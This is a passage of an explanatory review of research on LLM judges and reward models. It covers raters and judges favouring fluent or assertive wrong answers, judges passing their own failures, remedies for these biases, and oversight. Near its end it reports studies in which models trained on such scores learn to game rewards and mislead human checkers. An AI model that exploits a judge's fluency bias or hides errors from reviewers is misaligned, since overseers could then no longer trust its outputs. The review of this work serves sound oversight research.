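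It is also unclear how much of this familiarity comes from pretraining. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* compared how models continued the same human-written passages, at similar lengths, before and after the later training that teaches them to behave as assistants. A leading AI-text detector flagged 9.2% of the continuations written before this training and 98.5% of those written after it. The study is about writing, not judging, but it suggests that much of a judge's familiarity with polished assistant prose comes from later training.

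### What human raters reward

To collect preference labels, developers show people two or more answers and ask which is better. Checking a factual claim takes time and sometimes expertise, while length, layout and tone are obvious at once. In Wu and Aji's study, crowd workers rated fluent answers with major errors only slightly below correct ones.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone makes raters miss errors. They gave five language models hidden instructions to answer either assertively or cautiously, then had crowd workers mark factual errors in the answers. They also carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers that each group marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

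| Style of answer | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers had the most errors, but the crowd workers reported the fewest in them. The workers reported errors at over half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate in assertive ones. They were told to use Wikipedia or Google, but probably had little time to do so. They earned 60p for checking a pair of answers for seven kinds of error, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies a median of less than three minutes per pair.

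This is evidence that the instructions caused the difference, but it doesn't isolate tone as the reason. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, so their errors may have been easier to find. The researchers' sample was also small, with roughly 60 answers or fewer in each style, and they acknowledge that their own labels may be biased. Difficult language had no comparable effect. Crowd workers found errors in 4.4% of answers written in complex language and 5.1% of those in simple language, while the researchers found errors in 18.6% and 25.0%, respectively.

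Raters also let one fault affect their view of another. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that belonged to a different question. These were irrelevant but no less true, yet raters marked them as factually wrong more often. In another experiment, one group marked errors in 900 answers and a second group gave overall scores. Refusals lowered the overall score the most, while factual errors lowered it much less. The second group may not have noticed the factual errors, but either way, a reward model trained on their scores would learn to give such errors little weight.

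In larger collections of ratings, people also tend to prefer longer answers, though it is hard to tell how much of this is a mistake. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 ratings that 1,396 people gave in late 2023. Before rating any answers, participants scored how important various qualities were to them, giving factuality an average of 89 out of 100. Among answers to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, and the same increase in the use of lists and headings with a rating 1.9 points higher. These effects are modest compared with the typical gap of 52 points between the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers to a prompt. Half the answers were 57 words or shorter, so the longer ones may often have been more informative.

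*JudgmentBench* (2026) tried to separate the effect of length from that of quality. Its annotators compared outputs that differed in quality by design, and the better ones were usually longer. For 300 comparisons, the researchers regenerated the worse output to be longer than the better one. They estimate that about 66% of the annotators' original above-chance preference for the better outputs was associated with length. They warn that this isn't necessarily bias, because length and quality may be inherently linked.

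*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a weaker pattern in another set of human preferences. The chosen answers were only slightly longer on average, and neither length, politeness nor sentiment could separate them from the rejected ones. But even a small preference, if consistent, can have a large effect on a model trained on it.

### How a reward model learns the wrong order

Developers usually turn these choices into scores with the formula given earlier for reward models. It is known as the Bradley–Terry model, and *r* is an answer's score:

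P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A))).

Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

Suppose raters check correctness 40% of the time, and always judge it correctly when they do. Otherwise they choose the more fluent answer, or flip a coin if the answers are equally fluent. When a correct answer is compared with an equally fluent wrong one, they choose the correct one 70% of the time, because they get 40% from checking and half of the remaining 60% from coin flips. When a correct but plain answer is compared with a wrong but fluent one, they choose the correct one only 40% of the time.

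If the training data contain only these kinds of pair, the following scores fit the raters' choices exactly. (Only the differences matter, so the wrong, fluent answer can have a score of 0.)

| Answer | Fitted score |
|---|---|
| Correct, fluent | 0.85 |
| Wrong, fluent | 0 |
| Correct, plain | −0.41 |
| Wrong, plain | −1.25 |

This reward model gives 0.85 points for correctness and 1.25 for fluency. On test pairs matched for fluency, it always ranks the correct answer first, although the raters did so only 70% of the time. It gets every pair wrong when the correct answer is plain and the wrong one is fluent.

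More labels of the same kind don't help, because they only estimate the 40% more precisely, which makes the reward model more certain to rank the wrong answer first. Taking a majority vote makes the labels worse. If three such raters judge each crossed pair independently, the majority chooses the correct answer only 35% of the time.

Adding pairs in which the correct answer is also the more fluent one doesn't solve the problem either, because raters choose the same answer whether or not they check. With equal numbers of each kind of pair, the best fit gives about 1.1 points for correctness and 1.8 for fluency. The correct answer scores higher in the crossed pairs only if raters check more than half the time.

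This reward model makes reversals but doesn't mask errors, since an error lowers the score by 0.85 points in either style. It could learn masking if fluent prose also made raters less likely to check. Suppose they check 40% of pairs in which both answers are plain but only 20% of pairs in which both are fluent. They would then choose the correct answer in 60% of the fluent pairs, and an error in a fluent answer would lower its score by only 0.41 points. The results for assertive answers suggest that a confident tone can have a similar effect.

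### Evidence from real reward models

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied a widely used collection of preference data and four reward models trained on it. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer had a list or similar structure, that answer was labeled the better one 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

They then tested these reward models, along with three LLM judges, on answers rewritten to have more structure, length, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They used Reber and colleagues' double-rewriting method to cancel out accidental changes. People also judged 100 of the pairs for each feature.

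The models preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time. This figure and the raters' 65.5% measure different things, so the gap doesn't show that the models greatly exaggerated the raters' taste. Ordinary pairs differ in many ways, and structure is only one influence on the choice. When two answers are otherwise equal, even a tiny bonus for structure decides the result every time, so a high win rate shows that the bonus is consistent but not how large it is.

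People liked the added structure too, and the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they differed on more than half of the pairs. Across all five features, the amount of a feature had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's, so the models had not simply learned people's preferences.

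The matched rewrites are causal evidence that presentation changes a judge's preferences, but they don't show where the effect came from. The reward models could have learned a consistent preference for jargon from an imbalance as small as 54.4%, or the preference could have come from earlier training. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models with extra pairs labeled in favor of the version with less of the feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Labels can therefore change the bias, which makes it more plausible that they helped create it. This isn't proof, because labels could also weaken a bias that came from pretraining.

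### Labels made by other models

Human labels are expensive, so developers also use a language model to choose between answers and then train new judges on those choices. If the language model favors fluent but wrong answers, the new judges will learn to do the same.

The new judge could even be worse. In the example above, the human raters chose the correct, plain answer in 40% of crossed pairs, but the reward model trained on their choices always scores the wrong, fluent answer higher. If a developer keeps only the reward model's verdicts, the wrong answer wins every crossed pair in the next model's training data, with no sign that the raters were divided. Keeping the predicted probabilities would preserve the 40%, but the wrong answer would still rank higher.

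How much this matters in practice is uncertain. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) lists the data used in a judge's later training and the style of the answers among the factors that affect self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found that judges can also favor other models from the same company. On the simple instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at high reasoning effort was 53% more likely to wrongly pass a failure by Claude Haiku 4.5 than one by an unrelated model.

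We would expect this if related models had learned from similar labels, but they probably also share much else, such as their pretraining data. A better test would be to train two copies of a model on the same pairs, one with human labels and one with labels from a biased judge, and compare their fluency effects.

### Training on checkable outcomes

Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers. For example, a program might run the model's code against a set of tests and give a reward only if the code passes. This is like the raters in the example checking 100% of the time. The model gets no reward for fluency unless it helps the model get the right answer, so this kind of training should weaken the confusion.

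Training a model on answers that can be checked may not weaken its confusion of fluency with correctness on every task. This training rewards the model's own solutions, and learning to write correct programs doesn't necessarily make it as good at judging other people's. Checking the final answer also doesn't teach the model whether an argument is sound, and many tasks, such as giving advice or reviewing a paper, have no simple check.

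The cleanest way to find out would be to run the four-cell test on the same judge before and after such training. The available evidence is less direct. In the RM-Bench results described earlier, misleading style affected GPT-6 Astra much less than JEV, which doesn't write out its reasoning. This is encouraging, but the two judges differ in many other ways.

Pombal and colleagues provide a partial check, because their requirements are objective and their judges include GPT-5, a type of reasoning model that developers usually train partly on checkable problems. On the simple instructions, GPT-5 wrongly passed 22% of its own failures and 15% of those by unrelated models. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, wrongly passed 99% and 96%. GPT-5 made far fewer of these errors but still passed its own failures more often, though the difference could be chance because it had only 32 failures of its own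 to judge.

The pattern was much clearer on coding problems. GPT-5 judged 97% of test results correctly, the best of the 12 judges, but it was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. More reasoning didn't clearly help. On the simple instructions, GPT-5 was 71% more likely to wrongly pass its own failures at low reasoning effort and 60% more likely at high effort, but both estimates are very uncertain.

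Judges that have probably had checkable training make fewer mistakes, but they can still strongly prefer their own outputs. That preference isn't the same as a preference for fluency, so we can't tell from these results how much checkable training reduces the fluency effect.

### When the judge lacks the knowledge

GPT-5's coding results may have a simpler explanation. If it misunderstood a problem when writing a program, it may misunderstand the problem the same way when judging that program. It would then miss its own mistakes more often than other models', even if it had no preference for its own style.

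Pombal and colleagues partly address this. They found that judges in general had more trouble spotting stronger models' failures, which makes a simple comparison unfair to GPT-5. When they used only tests that both GPT-5 and another strong model had failed, GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to wrongly pass its own program. This controls for test difficulty, but two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, and GPT-5 may overlook only the kind of mistake its own program made.

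Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a more direct comparison. They had a judge compare its own wrong answer to a question with a better one. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer and repeated the comparison. If the judge chooses the other model's wrong answer as often as its own, its mistakes don't come from favoring itself.

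On a set of maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 33% and other models' wrong answers 38%, so it showed no self-preference. On general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers 65% and other models' wrong answers 42%, so some self-preference remained. Across all the experiments, the swap accounted for an average of 89.6% of what earlier methods would have measured as self-preference. Having the judges reason before answering reduced the remaining self-preference for some models but increased it for others.

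Most of the judges' mistakes therefore came from difficulty with the question, not from recognizing their own work. But fluency could still be a cause, because the replacement answers also came from language models and were probably just as fluent. A judge that couldn't work out the correct answer might have chosen either response because it read well.

Murugadoss and colleagues' results are similarly ambiguous. When models rated the logical correctness of answers, GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.68, compared with 0.34 for Llama 3 70B. GPT-4 was the only model that gave low scores to bad answers, while the others consistently rated illogical ones "very good". Murugadoss and colleagues suggest that a judge must be able to solve a task to grade it. This is probably part of the explanation, but without plain versions of the same answers we can't tell whether the weaker judges were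 also responding to the prose.

To separate the causes, a tester could give the judge fluent and plain versions of the same wrong answers, first without a verified solution and then with one. The table uses invented numbers to show how often the judge might accept these answers under each explanation.

| Why the judge accepts wrong answers | Fluent, no solution | Plain, no solution | Fluent, with solution | Plain, with solution |
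|---|---|---|---|---|
| It lacks the knowledge | 60% | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| It relies on fluency when it lacks the knowledge | 70% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| It rewards fluency even when it has the knowledge | 60% | 30% | 60% | 30% |

If the judge only lacks knowledge, fluency makes no difference, and putting the solution in the prompt fixes most of its mistakes. If the judge uses fluency as a substitute for knowledge, it treats fluent and plain answers differently, but stops when given the solution. If the difference remains with the solution in the prompt, fluency affects the judge even when it has what it needs to check the answer.

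Existing results suggest that more than one of these explanations is true. Reference solutions prevented most of GPT-4's mistakes in Zheng and colleagues' maths test, which suggests that it made them because it lacked knowledge. But lack of knowledge can't easily explain why GPT-4o, in the experiment on hedging, accepted fewer correct answers when they were hedged, even though it had the reference answers.

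## How to make a judge depend less on fluency

If a judge relies on fluency only when it can't check an answer, the remedy should be to give it something to check the answer against. If it rewards fluency even when it has the solution, it needs different instructions, a correction to its scores, or new training. Few experiments on these remedies measured the effect of fluency. Most measured accuracy or consistency, which can improve even if fluency affects the judge's scores as much as before.

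### Reference answers

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 questions with reference answers. Experts then marked six models' answers to these questions and to 40 maths and reasoning questions, 1,200 answers in all. The table shows how well GPT-4o agreed with the experts (kappa) when it had to pick the correct answer from a pair.

| Reference in the prompt | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
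|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The expert's answer helped most where GPT-4o didn't know the answer itself. Its own answer made matters worse there.

The main drawback is the expert time needed, about an hour to write and check each question and its answer. It takes less time to have a model write the references and people check them. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' average kappa was 0.61 with its verified answers as references, compared with 0.69 with the experts' references and 0.46 with no reference. The checking is essential, because 15 of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the maths and reasoning questions, taken from an existing benchmark, had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

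Newer judges still need references for questions they can't answer from memory. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) computed the answers to 755 questions about solar cells from a database of 45,441 devices. They then had Claude Opus 5.5 mark 4,530 answers from six AI systems.

| What Claude saw besides the question and answer | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
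|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Retrieved passages and query logs | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| The reference answer | 0.1% | 2.3% |

Without a reference, the much smaller Qwen3-14B accepted 46% of the wrong answers. It also ranked the six systems badly, and the system it put first answered from memory and was right only 4% of the time. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026) found the same leniency in three languages. Adding the reference changed up to 85% of the verdicts in some of their tests, and a sample of human judgments generally supported the changes. They recommend testing a judge with references on a sample before relying on it without them.

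Reference answers work best when a question has a single right answer. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), 11 of 14 decision models got 90% to 93% of JudgeBench pairs right with a reference, about as many as Claude Opus. But on a benchmark where many questions have no single checkable answer, most of these models did worse with a reference than with a checklist. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) suggests a reason. Its judges often treated correct details as wrong because the reference didn't mention them.

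A wrong reference can be worse than none. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) gave models deliberately false solutions to the physics questions they were marking. The models' average marking error rose from 4–12% of the marks to 29–60%, partly because they gave almost no marks to correct answers that disagreed with the false solution. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested judges on the inputs that AI agents give to software tools, and also found that they rejected many more correct values when the reference contained a wrong one.

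But judges don't always follow the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) swapped reference answers for different ones and told judges to mark strictly by the new reference. GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Judges often rejected answers that matched the new reference but contradicted what they had learned in training, and changing the prompt didn't solve this. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. An older judge may therefore ignore a correct reference that is newer than its training data.

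### Incomplete references and retrieved facts

Even a correct reference can make a judge too strict if it lists only some of the acceptable answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had people check answers to general-knowledge questions, and estimated that about 30% of the answers that a public dataset marked wrong were correct.

Their grader, FactForm, accepts an answer that matches a reference unless it contains a serious factual error. Otherwise it uses a short note based on Wikipedia. The search for the note uses only the question, so a persuasive answer can't influence which evidence the judge sees. The judge then fills in a form that records whether the answer matches the references, whether the note supports it and whether it contains a serious error. A program converts most of the entries into a score from 0 to 1.

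| Judge | Average score for wrong answers | Average deduction from correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Best judge with references only | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| FactForm | 0.07 | 0.08 |

FactForm's error was much lower on correct answers but slightly higher on wrong ones, and the average of the two fell from 0.112 to 0.077. Without the note, the average was 0.087, so most of the improvement came from the form and from letting the judge use its own knowledge, not from the retrieved facts. FactForm cost about a third of a cent per answer, four times as much as an ordinary judge with references. The ordinary judge was more accurate on answers that the dataset's references marked as correct, so FactForm may not be worth the extra cost when the references are complete. A badly worded note can also lead FactForm to accept a wrong answer.

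Retrieved text helps most when it directly settles the claim. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that was asked the cost of adding a second floor to a house. It replied, fluently and cautiously, that its sources didn't give the cost. A judge that saw only this reply found no error in three attempts. When it also saw the sources, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

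On a larger set of claims, Kumar and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on faulty items and on sound ones. Their three judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source text and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. Having the source made far more difference than the choice of judge, even though the judges' prices differed by a factor of at least ten. In one test, giving the judge only the most relevant 11% of the text preserved 98% of its ability to find errors.

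The passages hardly helped Claude with the solar-cell questions, because eight passages aren't enough to confirm a median that depends on hundreds of papers. Retrieval can also return the wrong material. When Kumar and colleagues supplied a plausible but irrelevant document of the same length, the judge made 20.9 false complaints per error-free answer, up from 12.4.

### Running tests and checking proofs formally

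A program can sometimes check the work directly. A comment saying "correct code" can't change the result of a test, so test results give the judge evidence that doesn't depend on presentation. But the tests have to be run. As described earlier, having Gemini write tests that were never run didn't protect it from such comments.

In the solar-cell study, giving Claude the correct answer helped it reject wrong answers much more than showing it the computation behind them. One of the six systems answered by querying the database. Without any evidence, Claude accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers. When it saw the queries and their results, it accepted 26.0%, because it could spot mistakes such as computing a mean instead of a median. When it had the correct answer, it accepted 0.8%.

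Tests take time to write and need a safe environment to run in. A judge can look for problems that the tests don't cover, but it shouldn't be able to overrule a failed test just because the code looks professional.

A fluent explanation can't hide a gap from a formal proof checker such as Lean. But the proof must be translated into the checker's language, and someone must confirm that the formal theorem means the same thing as the original, because the checker would also accept a correct proof of an easier theorem. If the translator fills in a missing step, the formal proof shows that the theorem is true but not that the original argument was complete.

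### Better instructions

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. When Alharbi instructed AI reviewers to verify a paper's claims, they found nearly twice the share of planted errors, though they still missed most of them. Requiring evidence for each complaint can also reduce false complaints. Kumar and colleagues numbered the source's sentences and made the judge cite one for each complaint, which reduced false complaints by 14%.

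Making the judge commit to specific findings before it gives a score also seems to help. When Feng, Zhang and Chen replaced FactForm's questions with a request for the probability that the answer was correct, the average error rose from 0.077 to 0.092, although the judge had the same evidence.

A separate correctness score is useful only if it comes from a separate judgment. GPT-4 stopped preferring smooth wrong answers when Wu and Aji asked about accuracy in a separate prompt. But Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that judging one criterion at a time instead of a whole rubric hardly changed how LLM judges compared with decision models. The separate requests cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. Their items didn't pit fluency against correctness, the case where separate prompts should help most. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026)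 also found, in several languages, that prompts work differently with different judges, which is a reason to test a new prompt on the judge that will use it.

Another option is to write the rubric before the judge sees any answers, so that an attractive answer can't influence the criteria. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang et al., 2025) tested this with SAGE, a set of 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares every pair of answers in both orders. SAGE measures how often the verdict changes with the order and how many verdicts would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. When the judge wrote one rubric per question and used it for every pair, the first measure fell by 16.1% and the second by 11.0%.

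SAGE measures consistency rather than correctness, so a judge that always chose the more fluent answer would get a perfect score. Feng, Wang and colleagues report that, across 13 models, inconsistency correlated at 0.8 to 0.9 with error rates on benchmarks with known answers. That makes SAGE useful for comparing models, but it doesn't show that making a given model more consistent also makes it more accurate. A fixed rubric doesn't guarantee agreement between judges either. When Song and colleagues had each judge write its own knowledge-based rubric, the judges agreed less.

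### Correcting scores for length and format

A statistical correction adjusts a judge's scores without changing the judge. It usually uses regression to estimate how much scores rise with length or formatting, then subtracts that amount. This takes little compute, but it unfairly penalizes longer answers when they are better.

Suppose that a judge scores four answers correctly, except that it adds one point to the long ones. The numbers are invented.

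| Answer | Length | True quality | Judge's score | After regression | After subtracting one point from long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Short | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | Short | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | Long | 5 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| D | Long | 7 | 8 | 5 | 7 |

The long answers score an average of 7 and the short ones 4, so the regression subtracts three points from each long answer. But two of those points reflect real quality. The only error in the original scores was ranking C above B. The "corrected" scores rank C below B and put D, the best answer, no higher than B.

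In the notation used earlier, with θ for quality and *c* now the judge's bonus for length, the regression estimates

*c* + (average θ of long answers − average θ of short answers).

This method gives the right length correction only when long and short answers are equally good on average. This is why Xu and colleagues recovered fewer of the best summaries after correcting for length. Controlling for an independent measure of quality would help, but having that measure for every answer would make the judge unnecessary.

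A better way to estimate *c* is to have the judge score long and short versions of the same answers. Here the difference would be one point, and subtracting it gives the last column. Writing and checking the matched versions takes some work, but a sample of the answers is enough.

Subtracting fluency's average effect from the scores of fluent work can't remove masking. In the invented example used to explain the four-cell design, fluency added 1.5 points to correct work and 2.5 to wrong work. Subtracting the average of 2 from all fluent work would put the correct, plain version (6.5) back above the wrong, fluent one (5). But an error would still lower the score by only one point in fluent work, compared with two in plain work.

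### Retraining the judge

Someone who controls the judge's weights can change what it learned. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models on human preferences. Before training, it uses simple rules to make a version of each preferred answer that differs only in being less stylish. During training, it measures how much the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one changes when the plainer version replaces it. If the change suggests that the model is relying on style, that pair of answers has less influence on training. For example, if the lead changes from 0.8 points to 0.3, the pair's weight falls from 1 to 0.5.

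This raised a small model's accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the wrong answer is more elaborate, from 41.3% to 50.0%, which is what guessing would achieve. Its accuracy on easy pairs stayed at about 91%. A larger model improved from 49.8% to 54.4% on the hard pairs. When the weights are calculated also matters, because the model's reliance on style changes as it learns. Calculating them once, before training, reduced accuracy on the hard pairs to 38.5%.

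The other kind of pair keeps the style fixed and changes only whether the answer meets a criterion. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) had one model write an answer that should get the opposite verdict, and another check it by comparing the two answers in both orders. Adding these pairs to ordinary training examples raised a small judge's macro-F1 for recognising correctness, a score that weights both verdicts equally, from 94.5 to 97.7 out of 100. The test items came from the same datasets as the training items, so the gain may be smaller on unfamiliar work.

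Training a reward model on pairs that differ only in correctness can't remove its preference for fluency, because both answers get the same fluency bonus, which cancels out in the comparison. The training set also needs pairs that differ only in style, labelled as equally good, or pairs in which the correct answer is plainer. To reduce masking, it should include errors in both fluent and plain answers, so that the model learns to penalize them equally.

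A third approach is to train the judge with reinforcement learning. The judge reasons about answers whose correct verdicts are already known and gets a reward when it reaches the correct verdict. This should teach it to check answers, provided that the verdicts come from something like a test or a planted error, not from raters who prefer fluent answers.

The evidence is thin. Feng, Wang and colleagues tested two sizes of JudgeLRM, a judge trained in roughly this way. In the larger one, the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the answers fell from 82% to 64%, with a much bigger improvement on maths than on factual questions. In the smaller one, it rose from 69% to 76%, which the researchers attribute to biases in the training data. Neither result shows whether the training made the judges less sensitive to fluency.

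### Using several judges

A majority vote helps when judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 10% of the time. But suppose they all make the same mistake on 15% of the items, perhaps because those answers are wrong but fluent, and make independent errors on the rest. Each judge is still wrong 20% of the time, but the majority is now wrong about 16% of the time. Adding more judges that share those mistakes could not reduce this below 15%.

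Real judges seem to be closer to the second case. Rao and Callison-Burch tested decision models and LLM judges on about 5,000 judgments with human labels from seven benchmarks. On the labels that JEV got wrong with the most confidence, the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if errors were independent. No jury they tested was significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

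Some of these shared errors may not be errors, because on items rated by several people, the raters had disagreed about 62 of the 72 verdicts that JEV got confidently wrong. The study also didn't vary fluency, so we can't tell whether good writing caused the judges to fail together. But it gives little reason to expect a jury to correct a fluency bias that its members share.

Juries can reduce random variation. In Feng, Wang and colleagues' tests, a panel of three weaker models was 13% less likely than its best member to change its verdict with the order of the answers on easy comparisons. For three strong models on hard comparisons, the improvement was only 2%. (Having copies of one model debate each other often made the verdicts less consistent.)

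Voting is also a poor remedy when every judge is too lenient. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the AICET research group at the National University of Singapore, reports that judges accepted over 96% of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of wrong ones. Majority voting helped only slightly, so the group proposes letting a minority of judges veto an answer. If five independent judges each caught 25% of wrong answers and rejected 4% of correct ones, letting any one of them veto an answer would catch 76% of the wrong answers and reject 18% of the correct ones. It would catch fewer wrong answers if the judges tended to make the same errors.

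### Choosing a remedy

The four-cell test identifies the fault, and running it again with verified solutions in the prompt shows whether missing knowledge is the cause. This takes far less work than writing references for everything.

If a judge misses errors regardless of writing style, the first thing to try is giving it more evidence. A program can check whatever it is able to, and the judge can then be given verified references for questions with one right answer and source passages for claims about a text. Asking the judge to locate specific errors takes little extra work and can be tried at the same time. If it still misses most of them, the next options are a stronger judge or human review. A jury of several judges is worth trying only after testing whether its members miss different errors.

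If the judge finds the errors but gives too much credit for presentation, more evidence may not help. An alternative is to ask for correctness in its own prompt and base any decision about correctness on that score alone. If the fluency effect remains, another option is to estimate it from matched versions and subtract it, as long as it is about the same for correct and wrong work. Retraining with style-only pairs makes sense when the judge will score a lot of work, especially if another model will train on its scores.

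For masking, the first step is to check that the maximum score isn't causing it. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that scores tend to bunch near the top of the scale when there is no reference, which can make this a problem. If the masking is real, the next step is to provide references or sources, since a judge that can confirm an error should be less likely to overlook it because of the prose. If masking persists even with the solution in the prompt, the remaining option is to retrain the judge on errors in both styles. The final step is to repeat the four-cell test on enough new items to measure masking.

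## Using such judges to train and supervise AI

AI systems increasingly produce work that people can't fully check. A reader may lack the expertise to follow a proof, or the time to go through thousands of changes to a program. Scalable oversight means supervising such work anyway, usually with help from other AI systems. *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes scalable oversight tasks as ones where expertise, cost or time limits what people can evaluate. Learned judges are an obvious source of help, but their errors are hardest to notice on these tasks because there is often no answer key.

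### Choosing the best of many outputs

A simple way to use a judge is to generate many answers to the same question and keep the one with the highest score. The winner will usually be better than average, but its score will also tend to be higher than it deserves.

Suppose that a judge's score is

0.6*C* + 0.8*F*,

where *C* is correctness and *F* is fluency. Both follow a bell curve, are independent of each other, and are in units of one standard deviation. The highest of 100 such scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The winner is therefore 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 units more correct than an average answer and 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0 units more fluent.

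So even a judge that gives more weight to fluency than to correctness picks answers that are much more correct than a random choice would be. But it gains only 1.5 units of correctness, while a judge scoring correctness alone would have gained 2.5. The first judge's score is also a misleading measure of progress, because fluency accounts for 64% of the winning answer's scoring lead over an average answer.

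The result changes if correctness and fluency are correlated among the candidates. With a correlation of ρ, the gain in correctness is

2.5 × (0.6 + 0.8ρ) / √(1 + 0.96ρ).

| Correlation among candidates | Gain in correctness | Gain in fluency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| −0.5 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| −0.75 | 0 | 1.7 |
| −0.9 | −0.8 | 1.8 |

When the correlation is below −0.75, the judge picks answers that are less correct than average. Such a strong trade-off is probably unusual. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, assertive answers had about twice as many errors as cautious ones. Even so, in an equal mix of assertive and cautious answers, the correlation between assertiveness and correctness would be only about −0.16.

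More correct answers could be less fluent on questions the model can't answer, if the correct response is an awkward admission of ignorance and the wrong ones are smooth inventions. The same could happen if a tight word limit leaves no room for an argument that is both careful and readable. It could also happen if all the candidates only just passed an earlier filter that added correctness and fluency together. Their totals would be similar, so the more correct ones would tend to be less fluent.

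The figure of −0.75 also assumes that the candidates differ as much in correctness as in fluency. If they differ twice as much in fluency, any correlation below −0.375 makes selection harmful. Such a difference is plausible on very hard questions, where nearly all the candidates are about equally wrong, though choosing a worse one then does less harm.

In this example, looking at more candidates always helps unless the correlation is too negative. The judge's top choice from 1,000 would be about 1.9 units more correct than average. Real judges can do worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated one large reward model as the truth and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When they optimized answers against a small model, its score kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell. This may be because extreme scores often come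 from unusual answers, on which the small model makes larger mistakes.

### Training a model on the scores

A small fluency effect does little harm when a judge chooses from a fixed set of answers. If the weights in the example were 0.95 for correctness and 0.31 for fluency, the chosen answer would be 2.4 units more correct than average, nearly as much as with a perfect judge. The effect may do more harm in training, because the model learns to produce new kinds of answer, and making an answer more fluent may be much easier than making it more correct.

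Suppose a judge gives a model four points for a correct answer and half a point for good presentation. On a hard question, more careful reasoning would raise the model's chance of being correct from 50% to 55%, which adds 0.2 points on average. Better presentation adds 0.5 points every time. Although the judge gives correctness eight times as much weight, the model initially gets more reward for improving its presentation.

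A judge's bias toward fluent answers might not matter for long in training. Once every answer is well presented, presentation no longer affects which answers get more reward, and only correctness is left to improve. A model could reach that point quickly for grammar and layout.

The problem may not always disappear this way, for two reasons. First, some kinds of presentation have no obvious limit. A model can keep making its results sound more important or its conclusions more certain, and AI reviewers gave papers higher scores for this than for more sophisticated language. Second, fluency can mask errors. A fluent model's mistakes are harder to see, and if fluent prose halves the penalty for an error, as in the earlier four-cell example, the model also gets half as much reward for removing one.

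### Do models learn to mislead the people who check them?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this kind of training makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. People then checked outputs from before and after the training without knowing which were which.

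For the questions, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For the programming problems, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because they had noticed that people usually checked programs with a few simple tests. This training used no human ratings.

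| Task and reward | Checking errors before | Checking errors after | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
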